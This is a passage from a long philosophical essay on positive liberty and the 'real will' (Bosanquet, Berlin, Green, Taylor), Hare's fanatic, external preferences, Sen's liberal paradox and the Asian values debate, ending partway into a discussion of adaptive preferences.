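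If Bosanquet spoke of an ideal or rational will instead of a "real" one, his conclusion would no longer follow, because making someone do what he would will if he were a better man is not making him do what he wills. Railton's fully informed adviser A+ might want A to go to sea while A still wants to stay at home. The bridge is a special case, since the man already wants to stay alive and lacks only one piece of information. We can check this by telling him that the bridge is unsafe. If we told the bookkeeper everything about life at sea and he still preferred his ledgers, we could not say that he really willed to sail. John Jones would need a different character, not just more information, before he wanted the life that Bosanquet says he wills.

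Hobhouse is less fair to Bosanquet on institutions. Bosanquet says repeatedly that they are imperfect, and Hobhouse acknowledges this. But a dissenter needs to know whether the particular law he objects to is one of the imperfections, and he can't work that out from the claim that institutions are on the whole wiser than individuals.

### Berlin's monstrous impersonation

Isaiah Berlin gave the problem its best-known form in his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1959). He distinguishes negative liberty, which a person has to the extent that nobody interferes with what he does, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The idea of self-mastery suggests that a person has one self that rules and another that obeys. Someone can then identify the ruling self with reason, and then with something larger than the person, such as a tribe, a church or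 a state.

The historian Quentin Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty* in the London Review of Books, finds that Berlin repeats Bosanquet's wording almost exactly when he contrasts the two ideals. But Berlin criticizes more than the idealists' state. In a passage quoted in TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin's Two Concepts of Liberty*, he describes a belief that the better educated and more rational may compel the rest. A revolutionary party can claim this right as easily as a king or a council of elders.

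Berlin accepts that it is sometimes right to coerce people for their own good, or for the sake of justice or public health. He objects when the person coercing them claims that they are not being coerced, since in their hearts they have willed it. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what a man would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. Hobhouse had made much the same objection with his example of John Jones.

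But Berlin also doubts that rational people would agree, a premise Hobhouse was prepared to accept. He thinks genuine goods can conflict, as liberty sometimes does with equality. Two islanders might be equally well informed and reasonable, yet one might want a community held together by the fleet and the other a variety of trades. If Berlin is right, even the institutions of a state that has been perfectly fair to everybody can't express *the* rational will of its people, because they may have several incompatible ones.

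Berlin says that in practice the idea of positive liberty has lent itself to oppression more easily than the idea of noninterference, which people can also abuse. He does not claim that positive liberty leads to oppression by logic alone, and he later called it "a valid universal goal".

### Green's three freedoms

Berlin named Green among the people he was criticizing. Green had described true freedom as a power, which all members of society should have alike, to make the best of themselves. Berlin wrote that Green was a genuine liberal but that many tyrants could use this formula to justify their worst acts.

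The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Green explains that he distinguishes three kinds of freedom. Juridical freedom is the absence of compulsion by other people. Moral freedom is the ability to respond to reasons, and people need it to be responsible for what they do. Real freedom is the good use of that ability, and amounts to self-realization. The embezzler who plans his thefts for years has moral freedom but not real freedom, and he has juridical freedom until the police arrest him.

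Real freedom requires the other two kinds of freedom, but they are not enough to produce it. Green says that "there can be no freedom among men who act not willingly but under compulsion". He therefore can't accept the conclusion of the argument from the real will, that a man becomes free by being compelled. He also says that the state cannot directly promote moral goodness and can only maintain the conditions in which people can use their faculties. The encyclopedia's entry compares the state to a runner's friend, who can train with her and discuss tactics but can't win the race for her.

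The entry concludes that Berlin misunderstood Green, since noninterference is part of what Green means by freedom. Avital Simhony's "On Forcing Individuals to Be Free" (1991) had defended Green along similar lines. They are right that Green's theory does not contain the inference Berlin feared. Green also denies that a society's institutions settle what its members may claim. He says that slaves have a right to freedom even where everyone accepts slavery, because their masters are capable of recognizing them as fellow human beings. Hobhouse, otherwise a harsh critic of the idealists, credited Green with seeing that it could be a mockery to say that a state's institutions made all its members free.

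But Green ranks juridical freedom below real freedom, and he was willing to give up some juridical freedom for more real freedom. He supported compulsory schooling, limits on working hours and restrictions on the sale of drink. According to the encyclopedia's entry, his state enables people instead of coercing them, but compulsory schooling enables children by coercing their parents. If a law closes the only tavern in a village, Green can tell a labourer who liked to drink there that he has lost some juridical freedom and may gain real freedom. The labourer can at least argue about whether the exchange is a good one, which he could not do if he had to accept that he had lost nothing. Still, someone has to decide what would help him make the best of himself, and Berlin's question about who should decide remains open.

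### Being wrong about oneself

In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor argues that a person can be mistaken about his own purposes without anyone else becoming the authority on them. He compares Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had very few traffic lights. If we counted only how often people are prevented from doing things, Albania might come out freer, since Londoners stop at lights every day and many never worship. Nobody thinks Albania was freer, because worship matters more than driving through a junction without stopping. So even a defender of noninterference must judge which purposes are important.

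Once we make such judgments, Taylor thinks, we have to admit that some obstacles to freedom are internal. A man may be too frightened of speaking in public to follow the career he wants. Another may wreck a relationship he values because he can't control his spite. Either man would be freer without the feeling, even though nobody was interfering with him. Since people sometimes fail to recognize such feelings for what they are, a person can be wrong about how free he is. Taylor is relying here on his idea of strong evaluation.

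Taylor denies that this gives the state any authority. He says friends may occasionally understand us better than we understand ourselves, but no official body could have a doctrine or technique for putting us right, because people differ in what would fulfill them. The bookkeeper may believe he stays ashore because he loves figures, when he is really afraid of drowning. A friend could help him become freer by pointing this out, but would learn it from knowing him rather than from knowing what the islanders admire.

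Some critics think the danger remains. Askland, in *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom*, charges Taylor with leaving an external authority in place, and *O que há de errado com a liberdade positiva?* argues that his account leads to the problems Berlin raised. Taylor's reply relies too much on officials being unlikely to know a person's purposes. A doctor at a state clinic might understand an addict's purposes very well, but it would not follow that she may lock him up, or that he is free while locked up. People can misremember their childhoods, but we do not infer that anyone with better records may decide what they do next, because their right to run their own lives does not depend on their being infallible.

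### Self-realization in Japan

Berlin's claim about how people abuse the idea of a higher self is partly historical, and Japan is a good place to test it because Japanese philosophers read Green himself. In the 1890 Imperial Rescript on Education, the emperor told his subjects to honour their parents, pursue learning and offer themselves courageously to the state in an emergency. Schools held ceremonies around the rescript. In January 1891 a Christian teacher, Uchimura Kanzō, did not bow deeply enough before it and lost his post in the uproar that followed.

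The demand for loyalty therefore came before Green had much of an audience in Japan. Nakajima Rikizō, who taught ethics at Tokyo Imperial University, introduced Green's work to Japan in the early 1890s. The philosopher Nishida Kitarō published a summary of Green's ethics in 1895, and a Japanese translation of the *Prolegomena* appeared in 1902. Green offered an account of duty that did not rest on pleasure or Christian revelation, and he gave social institutions a moral purpose. The historian Richard Reitan argues in *Making a Moral Society* (2010) that academic ethics in this period was less neutral than its practitioners claimed, and that they were taking part in a struggle over what the common morality of the new nation should be.

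British idealism did not always suit the Japanese government. In 1902 students at the Tetsugakukan, a private college in Tokyo, took an ethics exam based on a textbook by J. H. Muirhead, a British idealist in Green's tradition. One question asked whether an act done from a good motive could be bad. A student answered that if it could, we would have to condemn a man who killed a king for the sake of freedom. An inspector objected, and the Ministry of Education stopped allowing the college's graduates to become teachers without a state examination. The ministry evidently saw that a theory about the moral self could be used to judge rulers as well as to support them.

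Nishida's *An Inquiry into the Good* (1911) shows both possibilities. He takes the good to be the development and completion of the self, and good conduct to be whatever realizes personality. But he also describes the nation as a unified personality whose laws express a communal will, so that people who work for it help to perfect a great personality. This comes close to Bosanquet's view of institutions. Nishida then says that the nation is not the final stage, because personality requires a union of all humankind in which each nation keeps its own character. He adds that a society that ignores individuals is unhealthy. These points limit what a nation may claim, but he does not explain what a citizen may do when the nation exceeds those limits.

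Official teaching was different. From about 1910 the philosopher Inoue Tetsujirō, who had written a commentary on the Rescript, promoted what he called national morality, teaching that Japan was like one large family with the emperor at its head, so that loyalty to the emperor and respect for one's parents were fundamentally the same duty. The state's defenders thus put the imperial house where Green had put a common good open to every human being, and where Nishida had left room for humanity.

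In 1937 Japan's Ministry of Education published *Kokutai no Hongi*, a statement of the principles of the *kokutai*, or national polity, and distributed it widely in schools. It blamed Western individualism for much of Japan's trouble. It also said that people who gave their lives for the emperor were not sacrificing themselves, because they were casting aside their "little selves" to live a truer life. Hobhouse and Berlin attacked a very similar conclusion, that such a loss is no loss because the self that suffers it was never the real one. But the book bases its claim mainly on the sacred origin of the imperial line rather than on what each person's reason would choose. Buddhist writers had also long contrasted a small self with a great one, so the language need not have come from Green or Hegel.

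Philosophy had helped make it respectable to describe service to the nation as fulfillment rather than submission. The government then made disagreement dangerous, though it did not need Bosanquet's argument to do so. A 1925 law made it a crime to organize to change the *kokutai*, and in 1935 the authorities banned books by Minobe Tatsukichi, a legal scholar who had taught that the emperor was an organ of the state.

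The case supports Berlin in one respect, since the idea of a greater self was easy to adapt. It also supports Green's defenders, because the official doctrine had to leave out the parts of his theory that protect individuals. One was his claim that whatever is good must be good for individual persons, which *The Common Good, Freedom, and the State* (St John, 2021) puts at the center of his ethics. Another was his view that compulsion always takes away some freedom. Nishida had kept something like the first in his respect for personality, but he had no equivalent of juridical freedom. A reader who accepted Nishida's account of the nation could therefore regret what *Kokutai no Hongi* demanded, but that account gave no clear right to refuse.

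## What happens when an ideal concerns how other people live?

Berlin attacked coercers who claimed that their victims had really willed what was done to them. But a man may instead say openly that he wants others to live by an ideal they reject, and that he would want this even if he were one of them. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare called such a man a fanatic, and spent nearly twenty years looking for an argument against him. Economists and other philosophers came to the same problem by asking how much people's wishes about someone else's life should count in a community's decisions.

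### Hare's fanatic

Hare thought that a man who sincerely says he ought to do something is telling himself to do it, and that he must make the same judgment about any case with the same general features, whoever is in it. *Freedom and Reason* (1963) builds an argument on these two features of moral judgments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains with Hare's example of debtors. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B just decides to have A locked up, there may be no argument against him. But if B says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C ought to lock B up too, and he probably can't accept that sincerely. Even if B owes nobody anything, he has to accept that he should go to prison if he is ever in A's position.

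The argument works because B cares about his interests. For Hare, a person's interests are roughly what he wants or will want, together with whatever he needs to get it. Having a moral ideal means thinking that one type of person or society is pre-eminently good. Hare's example of a dispute about ideals concerns a strip club. The dancer wants the money and the audience wants to watch, so people who call her work degrading need not think that it harms anyone's interests. They are saying what sort of person they think one should be. If nobody's interests are at stake, there is no victim, so we can't ask either side how they would like to be in the victim's place.

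An ideal becomes dangerous when someone pursues it at the expense of other people's interests. Hare imagines a Nazi who believes that the world would be better without Jews and that they should therefore die. We show him apparently conclusive evidence that his own parents were Jews. Hare thinks very few Nazis would keep to their principle after that. But one who answered that he and his family must die too would be consistent, because he would be applying the same judgment to everyone with the same features, including himself. We couldn't move him by appealing to his interests, because he cares more about his ideal.

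Price (2004), in *Richard Mervyn Hare*, connects this figure with Hare's years as a prisoner of the Japanese, who made him work on the railway from Siam into Burma. Price quotes a correspondent of Hare's who thought the war had given him a "feeling for the limits of reasonable discussion with fanatics". In an early unpublished paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare imagines himself as an interpreter trying to persuade a camp commander not to send sick men out to work. He would make the commander see what the work would do to them, but after that, he says, "I can only leave him to choose".

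Hare's *Freedom and Reason* contains a further test. When a decision affects several people, whoever makes it should imagine being each of them in turn, with that person's desires, and give all these desires equal weight. A Nazi would have to weigh his wish for a world without Jews against the wish of millions of people to live. Hare's liberal accepts the test. He respects other people's ideals as he does his own, and although he may argue against them, he does not override other people's interests to advance his own ideal. The weight a fanatic gives his ideal does not depend on how many people share it or how much they want it. But in 1963 Hare could not show that a fanatic who refused the test was making a mistake in reasoning.

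### Ideals as preferences

In a 1972 paper, and more fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that people can refuse the test only by giving up moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now treated moral ideals as universal preferences. They differ from personal preferences in content, but get their moral weight in the same way, from the number and strength of the preferences they would satisfy. He also claimed that supposing I am someone else already involves wanting his preferences to be satisfied in that case, other things being equal. So anyone who judges for every position has to weigh the preferences of everyone affected. If he lets his own ideal override other people's stronger or more widespread desires, he is favouring a preference because it is his, which Hare regards as a kind of egoism.

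On Hare's view, a fanatic's ideal could still prevail if his desire really outweighed everyone else's. For example, a creditor might sincerely prefer going to prison himself to seeing debtors treated leniently. Hare thought this was possible but unlikely, and that most people who claim to have this preference have not properly considered what they would want as debtors.

*Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, an encyclopedia article, objects that Hare "invents a conceptual truth to dispose of the fanatic", which seems fair. Napoleon wanted to win at Waterloo. If supposing that I am Napoleon meant wanting whatever he wanted, I could never sincerely prescribe that men like him should lose. Hare therefore needs the weaker claim that I must give Napoleon's desire weight in proportion to its strength, but it is hard to see how the meaning of the word "I" could require exactly this much. Gale, in *Hare's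 Error*, similarly argues that Hare's analysis of moral words is consistent with his utilitarianism but does not entail it. A Nazi can imagine being his victim, know that he would then want desperately to live, and still want the victim to die, which is monstrous but does not seem to involve misusing a word.

Treating ideals as preferences also leaves out whether they are correct, which matters to the people who hold them. An ascetic thinks his way of life is good, and that it would still be good if he got tired of it. Hare gives weight to the ascetic's desire to live that way, but not to the possibility that he is right about its being good.

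In *Interests and Moral Ideals*, Berki (1974) rejects the distinction between interests and ideals that Hare began with. The islanders help to make this plausible. An old captain's wish for the fleet to have good crews after his death is an interest by Hare's definition, because he wants it, and it is also part of his ideal of a seafaring people. Berki agrees that liberals differ from fanatics, but he thinks we can explain the difference only in substantive terms, whereas Hare wanted to explain it mainly by the form of their reasoning. The liberal also has an ideal, of a society whose members leave one another alone, and he will frustrate the fanatic's desires to protect it. To explain why he is right to do so, we have to say that killing people for what they are is worse than stopping someone from killing them.

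Norton (1977), in *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?*, argues that the same distinction between interests and ideals leaves nothing in logic to stop anyone from becoming a fanatic. Hare tells people to act only as they could accept anyone acting in similar circumstances when interests are at stake, but to do whatever their own ideals require when ideals are at stake. He later removed this exception by weighing ideals along with every other desire, but this allows the ideals of a large enough group to outweigh almost anything.

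### Seventy against thirty

Suppose that in a community of a hundred people, seventy each have a preference of strength 2 that the other thirty follow the national ideal. The thirty each have a preference of strength 4 to live otherwise. The preferences for the ideal add up to 140 and those against it to 120, so the total favors the ideal, even though each dissenter cares twice as much as anyone in the majority.

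However strongly dissenters feel, they lose if there are few enough of them. If every member of the majority wants conformity with strength *m*, and every dissenter resists it with strength *d*, the majority wins whenever its share of the population is greater than *d*/(*m* + *d*). If *m* is 2 and *d* is 4, the majority needs more than two thirds of the population. If the dissenters care twenty times as much as the majority, it needs more than about 95 percent.

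*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) recounts a case like this that the philosopher Bernard Williams used against utilitarianism. In his case, the majority are so prejudiced that they find even knowing a certain minority is there very disagreeable. A utilitarian might well have to favour removing the minority, especially if it is small. Hare accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all their suffering, it ought to be satisfied. But he said that obviously no actual Nazis had such intense desires, and that critics were using fantastic cases to make utilitarians look like monsters. Chang answers that the objection doesn't depend on fantastic desires, because even if everyone's feelings stay the same, a large enough number of Nazis for each Jew would make the Nazis' desires outweigh the Jews' suffering.

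Hare also argued that people should not ordinarily make such calculations. He thought moral principles have to be simple enough to teach and to keep to under stress, and that a principle against persecuting minorities will do more good than letting every majority calculate for itself. This is good advice, because a majority that did the calculation would probably exaggerate its own feelings. But Hare still counts the majority's wish as a reason for persecution that a perfectly informed person would have to weigh. Williams doubted that such feelings should count at all.

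We also need some way to know that the seventy want conformity with strength 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a preference is hard to measure if its holder never acts on it, since people can feel something warmly and still be insincere about it. The seventy give up nothing by saying that everyone should live by the national ideal. If their real strength is 1.5, their total is only 105 and they lose. The thirty have better evidence of how strongly they feel, because they would have to give up the lives they want.

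### Leaving external preferences out

An external preference is a preference about how other people live or what they receive. In the example, all seventy of the majority's preferences are external, while the preferences of the thirty concern their own lives. If we exclude external preferences, the ideal loses 120 to 0.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he thought people have a right to equal consideration and respect when a community assigns goods and opportunities, and that counting external preferences violates this right through a kind of double counting. His example is a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, the swimmers have their admirers' preferences added to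 their own, while the theatregoers have only their own. Similarly, the wishes of seventy other people would support one of the thirty if he took up the national ideal, but count against him as long as he dissents. How much his way of life counts depends on what others think of it, so Dworkin would say the community does not treat him as an equal.

H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preference counts twice, because the admirers and the swimmers each count once. He is right about that, but Dworkin needs the moral claim that whether a man may live in a certain way should not depend on how many people admire it. That claim is attractive, but it doesn't follow from the rule that everyone counts equally, which the seventy also accept.

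The economist John Harsanyi gave a different reason. He thought that utilitarianism rests on good will towards other people, and that good will towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. He therefore excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. This exclusion deals with a case of Amartya Sen's, reported by Chang, in which a government either takes money from a richer man and gives it to a poorer one, or lets the poorer man torture the richer. Each man's satisfaction is the same either way, so if only satisfaction matters, the two outcomes are equally good. Harsanyi can deny this because he doesn't count the torturer's pleasure. But his reason does not apply to the seventy if they sincerely believe that the national way of life would be good for the thirty. Harsanyi later excluded external preferences in general, which requires a reason more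 like Dworkin's.

Both reasons matter largely because external preferences can easily restrict people's freedom. Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?* quotes a British report on obscenity, in which a committee chaired by Bernard Williams said that if we could coerce someone because others are upset by the mere thought of what he does, "one would be denying any substantive individual liberty at all".

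Critics reply that excluding external preferences discards much of what people care about. Parents care how their children live, and Dworkin himself remarks that many people who enjoy obscene material would strongly prefer their children not to. Others want an end to torture in countries they will never visit. The exclusion leaves out these wishes as well as those of the seventy, and it leaves out the wishes of anyone in the majority who wants the thirty left in peace. Hare was inclined to think that a full account would "assign weight to all preferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he has little choice under his own theory, since someone who must identify with everyone affected has no obvious reason to ignore some of their desires.

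In many cases, however, we can ignore a preference and still consider the reason behind it. Someone who wants torture abroad to stop wants this for the sake of the victims, whose own preferences count in full. The seventy may likewise argue that the national ideal is good for the thirty. They would then be relying on the evidence claim, and what matters is whether they are right. How strongly they want the thirty to conform is no evidence that they are right, and even their number is evidence only to the extent that they have judged for themselves.

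Preferences about one's own life that other people have to help satisfy are harder to deal with. The captain wants to live among a seafaring people, and he can't if all his neighbours keep accounts. If Charles Taylor is right that some goods exist only between people, such preferences are probably common. If we call the captain's preference personal, the seventy may get much of their 140 back. If we call it external, we ignore something he reasonably wants for himself. It seems better to say he may want company but has no claim to any particular person's. A man's wish to marry a certain woman also concerns his own life, but it has no weight against her refusal. This answer relies on her right to decide for herself, though, so sorting preferences into personal and external is not enough.

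### The guardian, the dissenter and the book

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with decisions that almost everyone would leave to the person concerned, such as what colour to paint your walls, even if most people would like them white, or whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if your neighbours object. Sen then shows that even a very weak right to make such decisions can conflict with the principle that society should prefer one option to another whenever everyone does.

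His example was a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Suppose instead that a guardian of the national ideal thinks a foreign novel will corrupt the people's character, and that a dissenter thinks it would do them good. There is one copy, and at most one of the two can read it. They rank the possibilities like this:

| | Guardian | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody reads it | The guardian reads it |
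| Second | The guardian reads it | The dissenter reads it |
| Last | The dissenter reads it | Nobody reads it |

The guardian would rather read the book himself than let the dissenter read it, because the dissenter is more likely to enjoy it. The dissenter would like to read it, but would rather the guardian did, because he thinks the guardian needs it more. The community has to rank the three possibilities. It accepts that each man decides what he reads, and that if everyone prefers one possibility to another, the community should too. Economists call this second condition the Pareto principle.

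1. If the choice is between the dissenter's reading the book and nobody's reading it, only the dissenter's reading is at issue. He prefers to read it, so the community must rank his reading it above nobody's reading it.
2. If the choice is between nobody's reading it and the guardian's reading it, only the guardian's reading is at issue. He prefers not to, so the community must rank nobody's reading it above the guardian's reading it.
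3. Both men prefer the guardian's reading it to the dissenter's reading it, so the community must rank them in that order too.

The community therefore ranks the dissenter reading above nobody reading, nobody reading above the guardian reading, and the guardian reading above the dissenter reading. This ranking is a cycle, so whatever the community chooses, it ranks another option higher. Econlib derives the same cycle from Sen's original story.

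The proof does not depend on having only three possibilities. Suppose that the guardian has the say between *x* and *y*, and the dissenter between *z* and *w*. The guardian ranks the four *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, from best to worst, and the dissenter ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. The guardian's say puts *x* above *y*, and the dissenter's puts *z* above *w*. Both men put *y* above *z* and *w* above *x*. So *x* is above *y*, *y* above *z*, *z* above *w*, and *w* above *x*, which is a cycle. If both had the say over the same pair, they could disagree about it. Therefore no method of ranking that has to work for any preferences can both respect unanimity and give at least two people the say over one pair each.

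Changing what we mean by freedom, or how we describe the options, does not seem to avoid the paradox. On the republican view, which Philip Pettit has defended, people are free when nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this view faces a version of the same paradox. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can arise even when we take account of how each person conceives of the reading, which the guardian may see as a corruption and the dissenter as an education.

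### Ways out

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. If we give it up in this case, the dissenter reads the book and the guardian does not. Both men would have preferred the reverse, but only because the guardian wants to protect the dissenter's character and the dissenter wants to improve the guardian's. We can reasonably doubt that such an agreement has much authority.

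The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell draw the opposite lesson from such conflicts and think we should base social choices on people's satisfaction alone. As Chang reports, they argue that anyone who gives fairness weight beyond its effects on satisfaction must sometimes favour a rule that makes everyone worse off. But adding up satisfaction alone would again let the seventy win.

Excluding external preferences also removes the cycle. If each man's preferences concern only his own reading, the guardian wants not to read and the dissenter wants to read, so the dissenter gets the book and both are satisfied. Excluding just one man's external preferences can be enough. If the guardian didn't care what the dissenter read, he would rather the dissenter had the book than read it himself, and they would no longer agree on the third step. The exclusion has the same drawback as before,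 however, since the guardian may care more about the dissenter's character than about how he spends his own evening.

Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people may have reason to waive their rights. The guardian would most like nobody to read the book. But if he insists on his right not to read it, the dissenter will read it, which is what the guardian likes least. If he waives that right, the second step of the proof no longer applies, and the community can rank the guardian reading the book first, the dissenter reading it second, and nobody reading it last. Chang also defends rights that people can give up. He would include unanimity among the principles of fairness and give it priority over the others, which would then apply only where people's preferences conflict. On this view, the thirty keep their protection because they object to what the seventy want. The guardian reads the book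 because both men prefer that to the dissenter reading it.

This arrangement is ingenious, but it gives the book to the guardian, who thinks nobody should read it. Once he has it, he could get his first choice by locking it in a drawer. Someone would have to watch him to make sure he read it, and two people who care about liberty might well prefer to do without the arrangement.

Robert Nozick thought rights should not be part of the community's ranking at all. On his view, rights remove certain matters from the community's control, and it chooses only among the possibilities that remain. Each man decides for himself whether to read, and the community does not rank those choices. This avoids the cycle, though both men may still end up with a result they like less than another they could have had. They are free to bargain to avoid it, but the guardian would need the dissenter's consent, and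 he could not get it by pointing out how many people share his ideal.

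## Who speaks for a people, and do its members endorse the ideal?

The guardian who wants to keep the foreign novel from his neighbour assumes that he knows his people's ideal, but somebody has to put such an ideal into words. A government can claim the right to do so by appealing to its office, scholars to the classic texts, elders to their memory of how people used to live, and a majority to its numbers. They often disagree, and each gains influence if the others give way. Even when they agree, ordinary members may accept the ideal only because they have never had the chance to live differently.

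Both problems arise whatever authority we give the ideal. If a minister made it up, then on the evidence claim it is evidence only of what that minister thinks. On the source claim the result is worse, because whoever gets to state the ideal would decide what is good for everyone else.

### The case for Asian values

In the early 1990s several Asian governments argued that Western standards of human rights did not suit their peoples. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Human Rights and the Asian Perspective* (1997) reports what two of them told the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993. The Chinese representative, Liu Huaqiu, said that where people commonly lack food and clothing, economic development should come first. Singapore's government called growth the foundation of any system that claims to advance human dignity, and said that development needs order and stability. This argument is not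 especially Asian, since a poor country in Europe could also make it.

Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister until 1990, made a different argument, about what Asians value. In *Culture Is Destiny*, a 1994 interview with Zakaria, he said that East Asians think of a person as part of a family, and of the family as part of a wider society. He thought Western societies had let individuals behave or misbehave as they pleased, at the expense of public order, and that people can enjoy freedom only in an orderly state. He advised Americans "not to foist their system indiscriminately on societies in which it will not work". Kim (1994), in *Is Culture Destiny?*, quotes this advice against him.

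Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean diplomat, made a more careful argument in "Asia's Different Standard" (1993). He accepted that no culture excuses genocide, murder, torture or slavery. But he thought the core of truly universal rights was smaller than many Westerners pretended, and that outside it good government might require detention without trial or limits on the press. His argument has the same structure as the membership claim, with the core of universal rights as the limit. The position is respectable, but it works only if the peoples in question hold the standards he attributes to them.

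Most of the evidence that East Asians endorsed "Asian values" came from governments. Singapore's government published a white paper listing five shared values. According to Times Higher Education's *Tigers, tigers spurning rights*, the most important was "Nation before community and society before self", and other East Asian governments endorsed the list because it suited their foreign and domestic policies. Two decades later, Kausikan (2014), in *1990s 'Asian values' advocate Bilahari explains the real reason*, gave a political reason for the debate, which the article sums up as diverting pressure from China. These motives do not refute the claim about values, since a government can say something true for a self-serving reason. But if officials would have made the claim whether or not it was true, their statements are weak evidence for it.

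### Sen's reply

Amartya Sen answered Lee in a lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He denies that Asia, with about 60 percent of the world's people, has any values that set its inhabitants apart from everyone else. Lee was thinking mainly of East Asia, but Sen finds even that region too varied. He cites an almanac's figures of 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists among 124 million Japanese; the totals overlap because many people practise both religions. The legal scholar Yash Ghai observes in Pravada's *Human Rights and Governance* (2024) that different religions contain different values, and that religion in Asia is sometimes a conservative force and sometimes a major factor for change.

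Varied traditions could still share a distrust of liberty, so Sen also looks at what they contain. He thinks it would be unfair to look for the whole modern idea of liberty, which is no older than the Enlightenment even in Europe. He therefore divides it into the claim that personal freedom matters for those who count in a good society and the claim that everyone counts. Aristotle argued for the first but left out women and slaves. Kautilya, a minister in India at about the same time, similarly wanted heavy penalties for anyone who forced members of the upper classes into servitude, but accepted the slavery of people already enslaved.

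In the third century BC, the emperor Ashoka told his subjects in stone inscriptions across India that other people's sects all deserve reverence for one reason or another. He extended this tolerance to the tribes of the forest. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Moghul emperor Akbar decreed that nobody should interfere with anyone on account of religion. But Akbar was not liberal about families, and the same set of decrees provided for sending a Hindu woman back to her father if she had left home for a Muslim lover.

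Sen's best example is Confucius, because the defenders of Asian values claimed him for their side. When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius told him to speak the truth even if it gave offence. When a governor boasted of a man who had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replied that among his people a son covers up for his father. So family loyalty and obedience to the state, which Lee's admirers tended to mention together, can conflict.

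Sen's examples are mostly emperors, ministers and sages, who tell us no more about ordinary Indians or Chinese than Lee does about ordinary Singaporeans. The examples do refute the claim that Asian traditions offer no support for freedom and tolerance, but we would have to ask people in those countries to find out what they want now.

Sen's conclusion does not depend on Ashoka. He holds that people have human rights because they are human, so a person has a right not to be tortured whatever her citizenship. Indians would have that right even if every Indian ruler had been a bigot. Sen also disputes the argument that authoritarian government promotes economic growth. South Korea and China grew fast under authoritarian governments, but the fastest-growing country in Africa was Botswana, a democracy. He finds it hard to reject the hypothesis that political rights and growth are unrelated.

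Kim Dae Jung, the South Korean dissident who later became president, argued against Lee from inside East Asia. He suggested that if Asian families kept order as well as Lee said, Singapore would not need to police its citizens so closely. The point is good but limited, because punishment shows only that some people do not comply. Every society punishes theft, and hardly anybody concludes from this that its members disagree about whether stealing is wrong. To learn whether the people who do not comply also reject the ideal, we have to hear from them, which is difficult where the government controls the newspapers.

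### How a culture comes to look uniform

The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, explains why outsiders so often believe a people's self-appointed spokesmen. In "Undoing the 'Package Picture' of Cultures" (2000), she criticizes the view that cultures are sealed packages, each with its own contents. On this view, every practice is either part of a culture or foreign to it, and a member who objects to one of her culture's practices must have borrowed her objection from foreigners.

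One of Narayan's examples is sati, the burning of widows, which only some Hindu communities ever practised. When British officials in the early nineteenth century were deciding whether to ban it, they asked Brahmin scholars what the scriptures said. The debate led people on both sides to treat sati as a central Indian tradition.

Narayan also points out that people with power accept the changes that suit them without comment and call the others a betrayal of the culture. Singapore is open to this criticism. Its government described a more adversarial press as Western, but it did not object on that ground to the stock exchange, the common law or the use of English in its offices. At Vienna its foreign minister warned that universalism could "deny or mask the reality of diversity", but the phrase "Asian values" could do so too.

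A people may still have an ideal. We can use Narayan's argument to test what a spokesman says about it, by asking which members dispute his account and which changes he has chosen not to mention. Some ideals would pass this test. For example, almost all the islanders might admire seafaring, including the women, the farmers and the bookkeeper.

### Three tests for adaptation

But even if almost everyone agrees, their agreement could be an adaptive preference, like the young monk's wish to stay in his monastery, and might not last if they had more options.

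Narayan's "Minds of Their Own" (2002) discusses the Pirzada women of Old Delhi, members of a Sufi community who wear the veil outdoors and live in partial seclusion. They complain about the discomfort and how little schooling they had. They also think the veil is proper for a modest woman, and they take pride in the standing it gives them. A woman who stopped wearing it would damage her family's reputation and perhaps her chance of marrying. Narayan thinks these women are striking a bargain on terms they did not choose, so it is wrong to call them either dupes or prisoners. Suppose one of them says she does not want to go out to work. Jon Elster, Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader each offer a way to decide how seriously we should take that as support for her community's ideal.

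Elster's test, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), concerns how the preference arose. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In such cases, Elster thinks, an urge to escape frustration has lowered the person's opinion of what she can't have, without her noticing. Someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with her situation does not have this problem. If the Pirzada woman once longed for a job and now finds working women vulgar, she probably fails the test. If she says that a job would be pleasant but would require her to give up too much, she passes, because she still sees the job's appeal.

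The test is hard to apply to a woman who never wanted a job because she never imagined having one, since she has not lowered her opinion of anything. Nussbaum raises this objection in *Women and Human Development* (2000) and proposes looking at what people are able to do. She lists ten central capabilities, which include being healthy, moving about freely, and having enough education to use one's mind. If the Pirzada woman can't read or leave the house alone, her contentment does not show that the arrangement is acceptable. Nussbaum cares about whether people have the opportunity and leaves them to decide whether to use it. Someone who fasts by choice is in a different position from someone who is starving, and Nussbaum likewise has no objection to a woman who could take a job but would rather not.

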